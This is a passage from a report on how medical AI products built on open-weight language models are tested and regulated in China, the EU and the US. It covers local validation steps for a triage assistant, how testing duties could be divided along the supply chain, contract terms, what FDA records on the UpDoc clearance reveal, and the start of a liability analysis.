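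This is sound advice, but it is not binding and doesn't suggest a threshold or a number of cases. It also recommends DeepSeek for spotting tumours and fractures on scans, but Yang and colleagues had to exclude cases that depended on reading images because neither DeepSeek model they tested could process images at the time. A hospital should therefore check that its model can do the task before measuring how well it performs.

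The binding rules deal more with the doctor's role than with testing. China's national rules from 2022 forbid automatic prescriptions by AI, and Wang and Zhou note that a doctor must make the final diagnosis. They also list the country's rules on registering AI medical devices among those that apply to DeepSeek installations. Jiang and colleagues argue that, in practice, regulation concentrates on technology providers and places few direct constraints on hospitals.

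Newer policies promote adoption and promise evaluation later. In October 2025, the National Health Commission (2025) and four other agencies issued opinions that set a target of AI assistance in almost all primary care by 2030. They also called for risk grading and a system to test large-model applications, but did not specify what a hospital must test before use. A draft security guideline from June 2026 would have doctors confirm every AI diagnosis and treatment plan and let patients refuse AI-assisted care, as Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports.

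All these rules rely on the doctor to catch the model's mistakes. A surgeon at a hospital in Xiamen told Liao, Chen and Li (2025) that DeepSeek had cut the time for a routine progress note from 10 to 30 minutes to about five, including the human check. That is a real benefit, but the hospital needs to know how many errors doctors find in those five minutes.

A hospital that installs a model itself may still use it through another company's application. Zhejiang's provincial hospital of Chinese medicine, for example, uses DeepSeek through an assistant called WiNEX Copilot, according to Huanqiu's *AI辅助医疗诊断 这个“D医生”靠谱吗?*. When a company supplies the application, the hospital should ask that company for the tests of the finished product.

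### The EU's in-house exemption

A European hospital that turns an open-weight model into a medical device for its own patients can avoid most of the Medical Device Regulation. Article 5(5) exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, but not on an industrial scale. The main conditions are:

- The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under a suitable quality management system.
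- It justifies in writing that no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It documents the design, performance and intended use, and publishes a declaration about the device.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects faults.

The condition on equivalent products is probably the hardest to meet. The article refers to patients' needs, and it is unclear whether low cost or keeping data in the building counts as one. As certified triage products reach the market, hospitals will find it harder to justify building their own. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would loosen some of the conditions.

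The exemption means that a notified body doesn't have to review the device, but the device must still meet the Regulation's general safety and performance requirements, which include validating the software. National authorities can ask for the documentation, but nobody has to approve it before the first patient uses the device.

An in-house device probably does not count as a high-risk device under the EU AI Act, because June 2025 guidance (MDCG 2025-6) ties that status to assessment by a notified body, which in-house devices do not undergo. Emergency triage tools are the important exception, because Annex III separately lists them as high-risk. A hospital that builds its own would be both provider and deployer, and would have to run the Act's pre-launch tests once the high-risk rules apply.

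A hospital that buys a high-risk product has only the deployer's duties in Article 26. It must follow the instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, and make sure that the input data it controls suits the product's purpose. It must also monitor the product, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if it suspects a serious risk. Article 26 does not require a test on local patients before use, so a hospital could comply in full and find out only from patients that the assistant works badly in Thai.

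### What US hospitals owe

US law has no comparable list of conditions. Licensed practitioners need not register devices they make solely for use in their own practice, and the FDA's policy on mobile medical applications does not treat them as manufacturers. In the FDA's example, a doctor creates a heart-recording app for patients, and colleagues in the same group practice may use it. The doctor becomes a manufacturer by promoting the app to doctors in general.

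The policy refers to practitioners, and it is unclear how far it protects a hospital chain that runs a model at forty sites. The FDA has treated hospitals as manufacturers before, when they reprocessed single-use devices. A hospital planning a high-risk tool should consult the FDA, particularly if patients will use it without a clinician.

Anti-discrimination law applies no matter who built the tool. Since May 2025, a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required health providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify patient-care tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. These factors are hard to identify in a language model, which has no fixed list of inputs and may respond to signs of a patient's background in a name or phrasing. The rule doesn't prescribe a test, but changing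 only those details in a set of cases and comparing the model's answers would be a reasonable effort.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance in September 2025. It covers governance, risk and bias assessment, monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. The two organizations also encourage hospitals to find out how a tool was validated and whether that evidence fits their own patients. A hospital that built its own tool has to produce that evidence itself.

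### A workable order for local validation

Suppose a hospital has built a tool that suggests an urgency level to the nurses who answer patients' messages. It receives 200 messages a day, and 5% concern emergencies. The figures are invented, but the order would suit most tools.

Before the test begins, the hospital writes down its pass marks and stop rules. It also records the exact weights, compression, prompt and guideline documents, and changes none of them during the test.

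The hospital should run the tool in shadow deployment, where it processes live messages but nobody acts on its suggestions. At ten emergencies a day, the hospital collects 300 in a month. If it finds no dangerous advice among them, it can put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of such advice in emergencies. Shadow deployment also exposes local faults, such as a link to the records system that drops the patient's medication list.

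To compare the model with nurses, two clinicians who did not build the tool judge each case without knowing whether the advice came from the nurse or the model. They should also check who arrived at the emergency department in the following days, because the nurse and the model may have missed the same patient. If the nurses missed six emergencies and the model missed nine, the model may still be useful. If it caught five of the six the nurses missed, the two together could do better than either alone, provided the nurses don't simply defer to it.

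The hospital should check results for subgroups. If a tenth of the emergencies involve patients over 80, the month-long silent run will include only 30 of those cases. Even if the tool makes no errors on them, its true error rate for that group could be as high as about 10%. The hospital can extend the silent run, add cases written by geriatricians, or exclude these patients from the tool for now.

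Before live use, the hospital can test how well nurses catch the model's errors by giving them practice cases in which some of the suggestions are deliberately wrong. If the nurses accept half of the wrong suggestions, the hospital should not count their review as a strong safeguard.

**The hospital should apply its stop rules.** Suppose it accepts missed emergencies at a rate of 1% and reviews 50 emergencies a month. It could investigate after two misses in a month and switch the tool off after three. At a true rate of 1%, three or more misses would occur by chance in about one month in 70. If the rate had risen to 10%, the rule would stop the tool in the first month nearly nine times out of ten. A rise to 5% would trigger it less than half the time, so two misses should prompt an investigation. The hospital should also switch the tool off immediately after any death or serious injury that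 the tool may have contributed to. Someone who did not build the tool should make the decision to stop it.

### What small hospitals lack

A hospital that receives 20 messages a day would need ten months to collect the same 300 emergencies. It may also have no clinician to spare for scoring and nobody independent of the project. A hospital without the means to test a model could still install one, because hardware is easier to get. Lv and colleagues put the yearly cost of running a 32-billion-parameter version at 100,000 to 300,000 yuan, compared with at least 2 million for the full model.

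Small hospitals can pool their cases. Five hospitals running the same frozen version of the model could collect 300 emergencies in two months, and each would then need only a short check of its own patients, software links and alerts. In the EU, they could share results and, with privacy safeguards, test cases. But a hospital that relied on the in-house exemption could not transfer its tool to a hospital that is a separate legal entity.

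Beijing has set up a shared testing service. A hospital or company connects its model, and the service runs standard tests, has experts review the results and issues a report, according to the Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *医疗人工智能应用评测体系簡介*. The plan covers more than 70 tasks, but it describes only the thoracic surgery part as complete. In the EU, the publicly funded TEF-Health network offers testing facilities, mainly to developers. In the US, the Health AI Partnership helps health systems with fewer resources to assess AI tools. Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare's *醫療機構應用生成式人工智慧指引* (2026) gives hospitals a free, non-binding checklist to use throughout a generative tool's life.

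An outside centre can find a model's general weaknesses, but not local faults such as unread alerts. A small hospital that cannot run even a short silent test should not use a self-installed model for diagnosis or triage. It should instead use the model for work such as scheduling, where staff can spot and correct most mistakes before they hurt anyone.

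## Dividing the tests between the parties

Under device law, the manufacturer is responsible for the finished triage assistant, but several useful tests happen before the manufacturer gets the model or after the hospital installs the product. Lawyers, economists and medical associations have suggested different grounds for deciding who should run these tests, mainly control over the product, the cost of preventing harm, knowledge of the risks, and profit.

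### Control, cost, knowledge and profit

Teichmann argues that a company's responsibility should grow with its control over how an AI system is designed or used. By that principle, the manufacturer is mainly responsible for the triage assistant, because it decided that Llama would tell patients how soon to seek care and chose the prompt, guidelines and filters. The hospital controls what happens once an alert reaches its staff. Teichmann uses the same principle to explain why the EU AI Act relaxes some duties for developers that release their weights freely, since they can no longer control what others do with the model. That is a good reason not to make Meta monitor hospitals, but it does not excuse Meta from tests it could have run before release, when it had full control of Llama.

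Another approach comes from tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. It would place responsibility on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research institute LawAI, applies this to an AI system that gives a user plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company deploying it could have added guardrails, and the user could have checked the answer. According to the paper, reasonable people will probably disagree about which of these would have cost least. It also cites the legal scholars Price and Cohen, who wrote that neither the developer of a medical AI nor the hospital is quite the least-cost avoider.

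The principle is easier to apply to one fault at a time. A hospital can find an unread inbox by sending a test alert at seven in the evening, which costs almost nothing, and the fine-tuner can cheaply compare its two versions of the model. But the party that can find a fault most cheaply may not be the one that can fix it most cheaply. If Meta discovered that Llama misses heart attacks in young women, it would have to retrain the model, whereas the manufacturer could add a fixed rule within days.

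The American Medical Association's policy, reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), is that liability and incentives should fall on whoever is best positioned to know the risks and avert the harm. But there may be no such party. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single company in the chain has a complete picture. The companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, and users may not know about faults found earlier in the chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly says that model developers have the technical expertise, while companies further down the chain know the context.

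In the example, Meta knows what it trained Llama on, the fine-tuner knows which medical texts it added, and the hospital knows that many of its patients write in Thai. These differences in knowledge support a duty to share information more strongly than a duty to test. Basing a testing duty on what a company already knows would also reward ignorance, because Meta could avoid the duty by never asking Llama a medical question.

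Profit is the weakest guide to who should test. Teichmann compares it to the "polluter pays" principle, under which those who benefit from an activity bear its costs. The manufacturer earns money from the assistant and the hospital saves nurses' time, so it is fair for both to pay for testing. But UltraMedical, the medical version of Llama that did so badly in MedHarm, is free to download, so a rule based on profit might exempt the organisation whose training caused the problem.

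Before launch, control is the clearest basis for assigning tests. Meyers and colleagues also see value in giving one company the main duty at that stage, because this avoids duplicated work. When unexpected harms appear after launch, they want every company in the chain to share what the others need to know. That would suit the triage assistant well, since the hospital will see failures that the manufacturer and Meta cannot.

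Interest groups tend to assign the work to someone else. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA for risk-based standards for post-deployment evaluation that would apply to vendors and developers. Medical groups told the agency that manufacturers should be responsible for reporting problems, according to MedTech Dive. Hospitals are right that they cannot investigate a model's training, but only they can check their own inboxes.

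### Whether model developers should run health tests

A test of the published model can help everyone who builds on it. Suppose a good test of how the model handles emergencies and drug doses costs $30,000, mostly for clinicians' time, and 40 manufacturers would otherwise each run their own. The developer could run it once for $30,000, while the manufacturers would spend $1.2 million in total. The actual saving would be smaller, because each manufacturer must still test its finished product. The developer could also correct any fault before releasing the model.

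There is also an economic argument against placing every duty on the manufacturer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a specialist company that adapts its technology. The two companies share revenue, and each chooses how much to invest in safety. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to food inspection. If restaurants must inspect every ingredient but their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers may relax their own checks.

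A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Each point of safety in the final product earns the developer $10 and the manufacturer $10. Adding *x* points costs a company *x*² dollars.

- **No rule:** Each company adds points until another would cost more than it earns, which happens at 5. The product scores 10, and each company makes 10 × 10 − 25 = $75.
- **A minimum score of 8, imposed only on the manufacturer:** If the developer adds nothing, the manufacturer must add all 8 points to sell the product. The developer then makes 10 × 8 = $80, which is more than before. The manufacturer makes only 80 − 64 = $16 but still sells, and the product's score falls from 10 to 8.
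- **The same rule, plus a minimum of 5 points from the developer:** The developer adds 5, the manufacturer adds another 5, and the score returns to 10.

In the researchers' full model, the companies also bargain over the revenue. The model is a theory of incentives, with no data on what companies do. It fits free weights less well than paid access, because the developer invests in safety only to increase its share of the revenue. Meta gets no share of the triage assistant's sales, so in this model it would invest nothing with or without a rule. Meta may care about its reputation or its own products, which the model leaves out. The finding is therefore a reason to be careful about rules that cover only manufacturers, but it does not show that such rules have made Llama less safe.

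One objection to making developers responsible for testing is that they cannot test for uses they do not know about. *Mapping AI Policy* argues that rules are blunter the further they are from the final use. "See a doctor tomorrow" may be reasonable advice in a tool that a nurse checks, but dangerous in one that a patient uses alone. A tenfold error in a child's dose, however, would be dangerous in both.

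Another objection is that testing duties could discourage open releases. Teichmann warns that too narrow an exemption for open-source models could have this effect, and that too broad a one could leave powerful models unregulated. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) expects that some suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses, including medical treatment, if duties to share information seem uncertain or excessive. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, though the views are his own.

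Whether the duty discourages releases probably depends on what it requires. If Meta had to guarantee that Llama was safe for triage, it might well forbid medical use instead. A duty to run a few hundred standard cases and publish the result would deter releases much less, particularly if it applied only to large commercial developers. That would be a sensible minimum, because a manufacturer that saw a poor result could choose another model.

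Fine-tuners could have a similar duty. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how regulators could require companies that modify a model to test it, to produce a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough), or to report incidents to the original developer. The paper warns that these companies may disable safety features by accident or lack the access needed for strong safeguards. Access is less of a problem with open weights, because the fine-tuner has the complete model and can at least test it fully.

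### Shared and independent testing

Manufacturers that use the same model could share the cost of testing it. In the example above, 40 companies would each pay $750 of the $30,000. But if the results are public, each company has a reason to wait for the others to pay. A membership scheme could give paying companies the results first, along with details of the failures. A public body could also fund the test, since it would benefit patients across all the products.

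Independent testers also have the advantage of not profiting from a good result. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that, for the most advanced models, liability after harm is not enough, and that government bodies or credibly neutral experts should check how developers investigate and reduce risks. Such oversight would probably be excessive for an 8-billion-parameter model. An independent laboratory needs no special powers to test Llama, but it would need cooperation to test the finished assistant because the prompt and filters are private.

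Sharing test results would still leave out what people learn from real incidents. Meyers and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't require the developer of a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold to exchange serious-incident reports with the companies that build on it. If the triage assistant contributed to a death, Meta might never hear about it, nor might another manufacturer whose product has the same fault. Meyers and colleagues propose a cross-industry reporting system with standard forms and protection for trade secrets. For health products, even a shared list of confirmed failures for each model version would help.

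### What a contract can secure

The manufacturer can use its contract with the fine-tuner to fill some of these gaps. Hall Render advises companies that depend on another company's model to review their arrangements for version control, audit rights, update notices, incident response and contingency plans. The manufacturer should turn these into specific promises:

- **Test evidence:** The fine-tuner supplies its results from before and after training, with the exact model versions and, in confidence, the prompts.
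- **Warranty:** This is a promise that a stated fact is true. "At most 8 of the 430 harmful requests in Annex A produced unsafe answers" is much easier to enforce than "the model is safe".
- **Notice:** The fine-tuner reports any serious fault within, say, two working days.
- **Right to repeat the test:** The manufacturer or an independent laboratory can run the same cases again.
- **Indemnity:** The fine-tuner covers certain losses if its model causes them.

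An indemnity is worth little if the fine-tuner cannot pay. The American Medical Association wants developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses in their agreements with users, and to carry suitable insurance. The manufacturer can ask its fine-tuner for insurance too, but it should still insist on the test results, because a company can sign a warranty without testing anything and hope that no one makes a claim.

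The hospital needs similar promises from the manufacturer. The American Medical Association's list of what AI developers should disclose to buyers is a useful starting point. It includes the product's limitations, the origin of its training data, evidence that clinical experts validated it for the intended patients and setting, and results from similar institutions. The association opposes payment for AI systems under agreements that bar people from discussing flaws or patient harm. A hospital should refuse any such clause because it would stop the hospital from warning others about a missed emergency.

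Several organisations have published contract templates. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) includes a clause on third parties that supply providers. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* reports that an EU expert community published non-binding clauses for public buyers in March 2025, with separate versions for high-risk and other systems. A public hospital could use the high-risk version when it buys the triage assistant. But Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, warns that clauses based on the AI Act carry its shortcomings into public contracts. One shortcoming is the lack of any duty to test on local patients, so the hospital should require that test in the contract.

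The AI Office may also recommend voluntary terms for the written agreement between a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers. Under Recital 90 of the Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 90* (2024), the Commission should consider the contractual requirements of particular sectors. For medical devices, the terms could include the advance notice of changes that manufacturers already need from suppliers under their quality systems. Schnurr wants any such guidance to stay flexible, because rigid terms could soon be outdated. In December 2025, the Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). Voluntary terms would save lawyers' time, but a developer could ignore them.

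### When nobody will sign

If the manufacturer downloads UltraMedical instead of buying a model from the fine-tuner, it has a licence but nobody to negotiate with. That leaves it three main options.

It can do more testing itself, including the comparison that the fine-tuner should have run. This testing takes clinicians' time, and it cannot reveal everything in the training data or ensure that anyone will report a fault discovered later.

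A manufacturer can get the model through an intermediary. Schnurr describes companies that use a model through a cloud service and have a contract with the cloud company but perhaps none with the model's developer. The cloud company can promise to keep a given version available, store logs and give notice before a change. It is unlikely to promise that the model recognises heart attacks. A specialist medical supplier might make that promise if it had run the tests, but it would charge for the risk. The manufacturer should check which promises cover the model's answers and which cover only the hosting service.

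The manufacturer can also choose a different model. A developer that publishes health results and announces corrections has already done some of the safety work, as Google has with MedGemma, although Google's licence creates other risks. A paid hosted model has a provider that can sign a contract, but the manufacturer no longer has its own copy that stays unchanged.

The triage assistant's manufacturer should first list what it cannot learn by testing. If fixed emergency rules can manage those gaps, more testing is probably the best choice, since the manufacturer needs most of those tests anyway. If they can't, the manufacturer should change the model or use it only to collect symptoms, with fixed rules setting the urgency.

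### Eight tests for the triage assistant

The table assumes that the manufacturer buys the medical version of Llama from the fine-tuner and sells the assistant to a hospital as a medical device. It shows the duties in force in December 2026, before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The entry **No one** means that neither device law nor the AI Act specifically requires the test.

| Test | Who is legally obliged | Who is best placed | Evidence for the next party | What remains if that party does nothing |
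|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model: emergencies, doses and languages | **No one** | Meta | Results by language, known faults and exact version | Each manufacturer must find the same faults itself |
| Refusals and clinical judgement before and after fine-tuning | **No one** | Fine-tuner | Both sets of results and a list of new faults | The manufacturer can run the comparison, or its filter may hide the damage |
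| Finished product: emergencies and minor complaints | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, with independent scorers | Pass marks, error rates by patient group and untested uses | No one knows how often it misses emergencies, and it should not go on sale |
| Whether patients understand and follow the advice | Manufacturer in the EU, through clinical evaluation; in the US it depends on the submission | Manufacturer, with a partner hospital | Study results, including what happened to patients | Patients may misread correct advice and stay at home |
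| Repeat tests after a design change | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Old and new results side by side | The hospital relies on results for a product it no longer uses |
| Scheduled repeat tests when the design has not changed | **No one** on a fixed schedule, though the EU requires a surveillance plan | Manufacturer | New results and a list of outdated advice | The assistant may follow an old guideline for years |
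| Trial run on local patients and records | **No one** | Hospital, with the manufacturer's help | Local error rates and software faults, sent back to the manufacturer | Poor results in Thai appear only after patients start using it |
| Whether staff see and act on alerts at all hours | **No one** | Hospital | Times of test alerts and staff responses | A correct heart attack warning may go unread |

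The manufacturer can run the first two tests itself if Meta and the fine-tuner do not. It cannot run the last two for the hospital, because they depend on the hospital's patients, records and staff. The sales contract should therefore require both before launch, name the person at the hospital who signs off on the results, and let the manufacturer delay the launch if the hospital hasn't run them.

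## Checking whether the tests were done

A hospital can demand the manufacturer's test results if its contract gives it that right. A journalist, or a buyer who hasn't signed yet, has to start with public records. These usually show whether a regulator has authorised the product, and sometimes which kinds of test the manufacturer ran. They rarely identify the underlying model or its version.

### What public records reveal

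| Where to look | What it can show | What it shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| FDA list of AI-enabled devices | That the FDA has authorised the device | No mark for devices built on foundation models |
| FDA clearance summary | Intended use, the older device used for comparison, kinds of test | Often neither name nor version |
| EUDAMED, the EU device database | Manufacturer, risk class and certificate | No entry for the underlying model |
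| App-store page | The seller's claims and the app's version number | Usually nothing |
| Model card | The developer's own tests of the published model | The exact version, but not which products use it |

The FDA compiles its list of AI-enabled medical devices mainly by searching the public summaries of authorised devices for AI-related terms. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page warns that the list is therefore incomplete. By November 2025 the page also said that the agency would explore ways to tag devices containing foundation models, and it encouraged manufacturers to mention such models in their summaries. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, counted 1,614 entries in the September 2026 update and still described the tags as a plan.

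A product may be missing from the list because its summary uses no AI terms or because the FDA has not updated the list yet. It may also not be a regulated device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA regulates only a subset of health AI. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* advises readers to check other sources before drawing conclusions. The best other source is the FDA's full database of 510(k) clearances, which anyone can search by company name.

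In the EU, manufacturers have had to register new devices in EUDAMED since 28 May 2026. For class III devices, they must also publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, which covers the clinical evidence. If the triage assistant is in class IIb, though, outsiders may see little more than its certificate. Nobody can search EUDAMED for devices built on language models, so the main way to find them is through their makers' announcements.

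An app-store page is even weaker evidence. The model usually runs on a server, so the manufacturer can replace it without releasing a new version of the app. The app itself may contain a clue, such as the "Built with Llama" notice that Meta's licence requires. But the absence of that notice proves little, because the licences for gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 don't require one from a company that runs those models on its own servers.

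### What the UpDoc clearance shows

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the doses, glucose targets and safety rules, and the software calculates each new dose from them. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by typing, speaking or chatting. The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older product in which patients enter data on a keypad.

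In June 2026 the company announced clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. The law firm McGuireWoods links that announcement to the December clearance. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, was less sure that the two concerned the same version of the product.

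The public record does not settle whether the tests were done. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database entry for K253281 lists UpDoc under "Calculator, Drug Dose". The agency's review, *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, mentions a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but never uses the words "artificial intelligence" or "language model". The company's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, does not name a model. Someone searching for AI products could therefore easily miss UpDoc.

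The two summaries describe the testing as follows.

| Test | What the summaries state | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Testing under IEC 62304, covering the expected uses | The number of test cases and the error rates |
| Usability | Patients and clinicians could do all critical tasks safely | The number of participants |
| Cybersecurity | Testing under FDA guidance | The results |
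| Clinical study | "No clinical testing was performed" | Nothing, since the answer is explicit |
| Accuracy of the conversation | Nothing specific | Whether the company measured it, and how |

The FDA's summary also has "Not applicable" under the heading for non-clinical performance, a few lines before it describes the software and usability tests. A reader could wrongly conclude from this that the company ran no laboratory tests.

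The most important omission is the accuracy of the conversation. Innolitics argues that because fixed rules calculate the dose, the main risk from the language model is that it records the wrong facts or passes them to the wrong place. For example, if a patient mentions feeling shaky overnight and the clinician's plan does not cover that symptom, UpDoc should lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. It can do so only if the agent records the symptom. By default, the software limits each dose change to 20%, which reduces the harm from a misheard number but does not help if a symptom never reaches the rules.

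The company may well have tested this thoroughly and given the FDA the results in confidence, so the accurate description is "not disclosed". But the company states that it did no clinical testing for this submission.

Innolitics traces UpDoc to a randomised trial at Stanford, completed in December 2022, of a voice-based AI that helped patients adjust their insulin. In 2024, trade reports named GPT-4 and Google's MedLM among the models behind UpDoc. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the trial can't have tested it. The trial supports the general idea of adjusting insulin by voice, but a buyer still needs results for the model in the current product. Both named models are hosted, so nothing suggests that UpDoc uses open weights.

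The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which requires data imported from another app to match manually entered values exactly. The summaries give no comparable standard for what the agent records from speech. The plan also allows new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, for instructions and the app's interface, but it is unclear whether this extends to the conversation.

Replacing the language model is not among the listed changes, but the FDA still might not review a replacement, because the company would first decide whether the change needed a new submission. If the company decided it didn't, there would be no new public summary. A hospital that buys UpDoc should therefore ask which model the product runs now and which one the company tested.

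### Finding a device built on open weights

No public record appears to identify an authorised device that runs on an open-weight language model. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 FDA authorisations and, according to IntuitionLabs, found no evidence of language models of any kind. The review ended in December 2024, a year before UpDoc's clearance.

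Foundation models for images have reached the market, but the public learns about them mainly from their makers. In December 2024 the FDA cleared an Aidoc tool that flags rib fractures on scans. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* reports that Aidoc announced only later that the tool came from its own foundation model, CARE1. CARE1 is not known to have open weights. Other image devices may well have started from free image-recognition weights, since researchers often build models that way, but a buyer would usually have to ask whether a particular device did.

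### Missing tests and missing disclosure

Several research teams have audited the FDA's public summaries. Their figures measure what manufacturers published, which can be much less than what the manufacturers tested. The FDA notes that the summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Of these summaries, 46.7% gave no study design, 95.5% gave no demographic details and 71.8% gave no results of a safety assessment. Summaries included safety results for 36.8% of devices cleared before 2021, but for only 13.4% of later ones. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that,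 for the 168 devices authorised that year, fewer than a fifth of summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of sick and healthy people, respectively, that a test classifies correctly.

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest audit to the question of which model a product contains. It screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, including traceability, which covers the origin of the data and the model, quality control and logging. Only 519 summaries contained relevant evidence, and 43 of those (8.3%) documented traceability, which is about 4% of all the summaries screened. Even those 43 may not name the model, because a mention of version control or an audit log could be enough to count. The paper acknowledges that when an item is missing, the manufacturer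 may not have done the work or may have done it without reporting it.

Clinical trials are easier to check because researchers usually register them. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for patient outcomes.

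The title overstates the evidence. The researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's pages, so they would have missed any that weren't linked there. A missing trial also doesn't mean that a manufacturer broke the rules, because the FDA's 510(k) route often requires no clinical study. Of the 1,430 devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025, 1,376 came through that route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

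Another check is to search the FDA's databases of adverse events and recalls. Lin and colleagues found adverse event reports for 36 of the 691 devices they studied and recalls for 40. Having no reports or recalls is weak evidence that a product like the triage assistant is safe, because patients may never report its worst mistakes.

### Whether published research covers the model in use

When a seller offers published research instead of its own test results, the buyer should check which model the researchers tested and on whom. An early review by Bedi and colleagues covered 519 evaluations of language models in health care up to February 2024. Jiang and colleagues note that only 5% of these used real patient data. The rest could test a model's knowledge, but showed little about how it would respond to a real patient's incomplete or contradictory account.

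The literature has grown greatly since then. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) described a randomised, controlled or prospective study. Among records on safety guardrails, the share was 0.7%.

The average gap between a model's release and the publication of a study on it has also grown, from about four months to 18. Among randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested one whose developer no longer released new versions.

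If the triage assistant runs a pinned copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a good 2024 study of that version is more relevant than a 2026 study of a newer model. The buyer therefore has to check that a study tested the same version the product uses, which is often impossible. Half of the randomised trials that named a model did not specify its version, compared with about 17% of studies that compared models with one another. Bin Tareaf and colleagues identified the models from titles and abstracts, so some trials may give the version in the full paper. Medical models such as MedGemma and OpenBioLLM made up 1.6% of all model mentions, so a buyer of a product built on one of them may find no independent study of that model.

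### What to request

A regulator can order a manufacturer to hand over its technical files. A journalist can request a 510(k) file from the FDA under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information, possibly including the model's name. A buyer has the simplest option, which is to make the purchase depend on the manufacturer's answers about testing.

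Innolitics lists the FDA's proposed contents for a model developer's master file, which are a good basis for the buyer's questions about the model. The buyer also needs documents about the product itself.

| Document to request | Warning sign in the answer |
|---|---|
| Name and exact version of the model, who fine-tuned it and, for open weights, a fingerprint of the files | "We use the latest AI", or only a family name such as "Llama" |
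| The clearance or certificate, with the intended use it covers | The clearance covers a dose calculator, but the salesperson is describing a chatbot that gives advice |
| Plan and results of the finished-product test | An exam score from the developer's model card, or "95% accurate" with no number of cases |
| Safety results before and after fine-tuning | "The original developer already tested it" |
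| A dated log of changes to the model, prompt and filters, with repeat tests | The test is older than the current version |
| Known faults, complaints and untested patient groups | "None" |

A manufacturer may refuse to share its test results to protect trade secrets, so a refusal does not prove that it skipped the tests. The buyer can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement or to have an independent clinician read the results. If the manufacturer still refuses, the buyer should treat the product as untested and either run the tests itself or choose another product.

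## Liability when a test was missing or inadequate

Sometimes nobody notices that a test is missing until an injured patient's lawyer asks for the results. Suppose a 58-year-old man tells the triage assistant on the hospital's website that he has had pressure in his chest for an hour. The assistant advises him to see his doctor on Monday. He waits, and the heart attack permanently damages his heart. He could sue the manufacturer, the hospital, the fine-tuner and Meta. In the US and the EU, his best claim is probably against the manufacturer, and his claim against Meta is much weaker, especially in the US.

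### What the patient must prove in the US

State law governs most injury claims, so the details vary. To prove *negligence*, the patient must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under *strict product liability*, the patient must show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. In many states, proving a design defect requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

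Many courts treat a missing test as part of a claim that the company designed the product badly or gave inadequate warnings, rather than recognising a separate claim for failure to test. The patient may therefore win without proving anything about testing. For example, he could argue that a fixed rule giving emergency advice for chest pain would have been cheap and effective.

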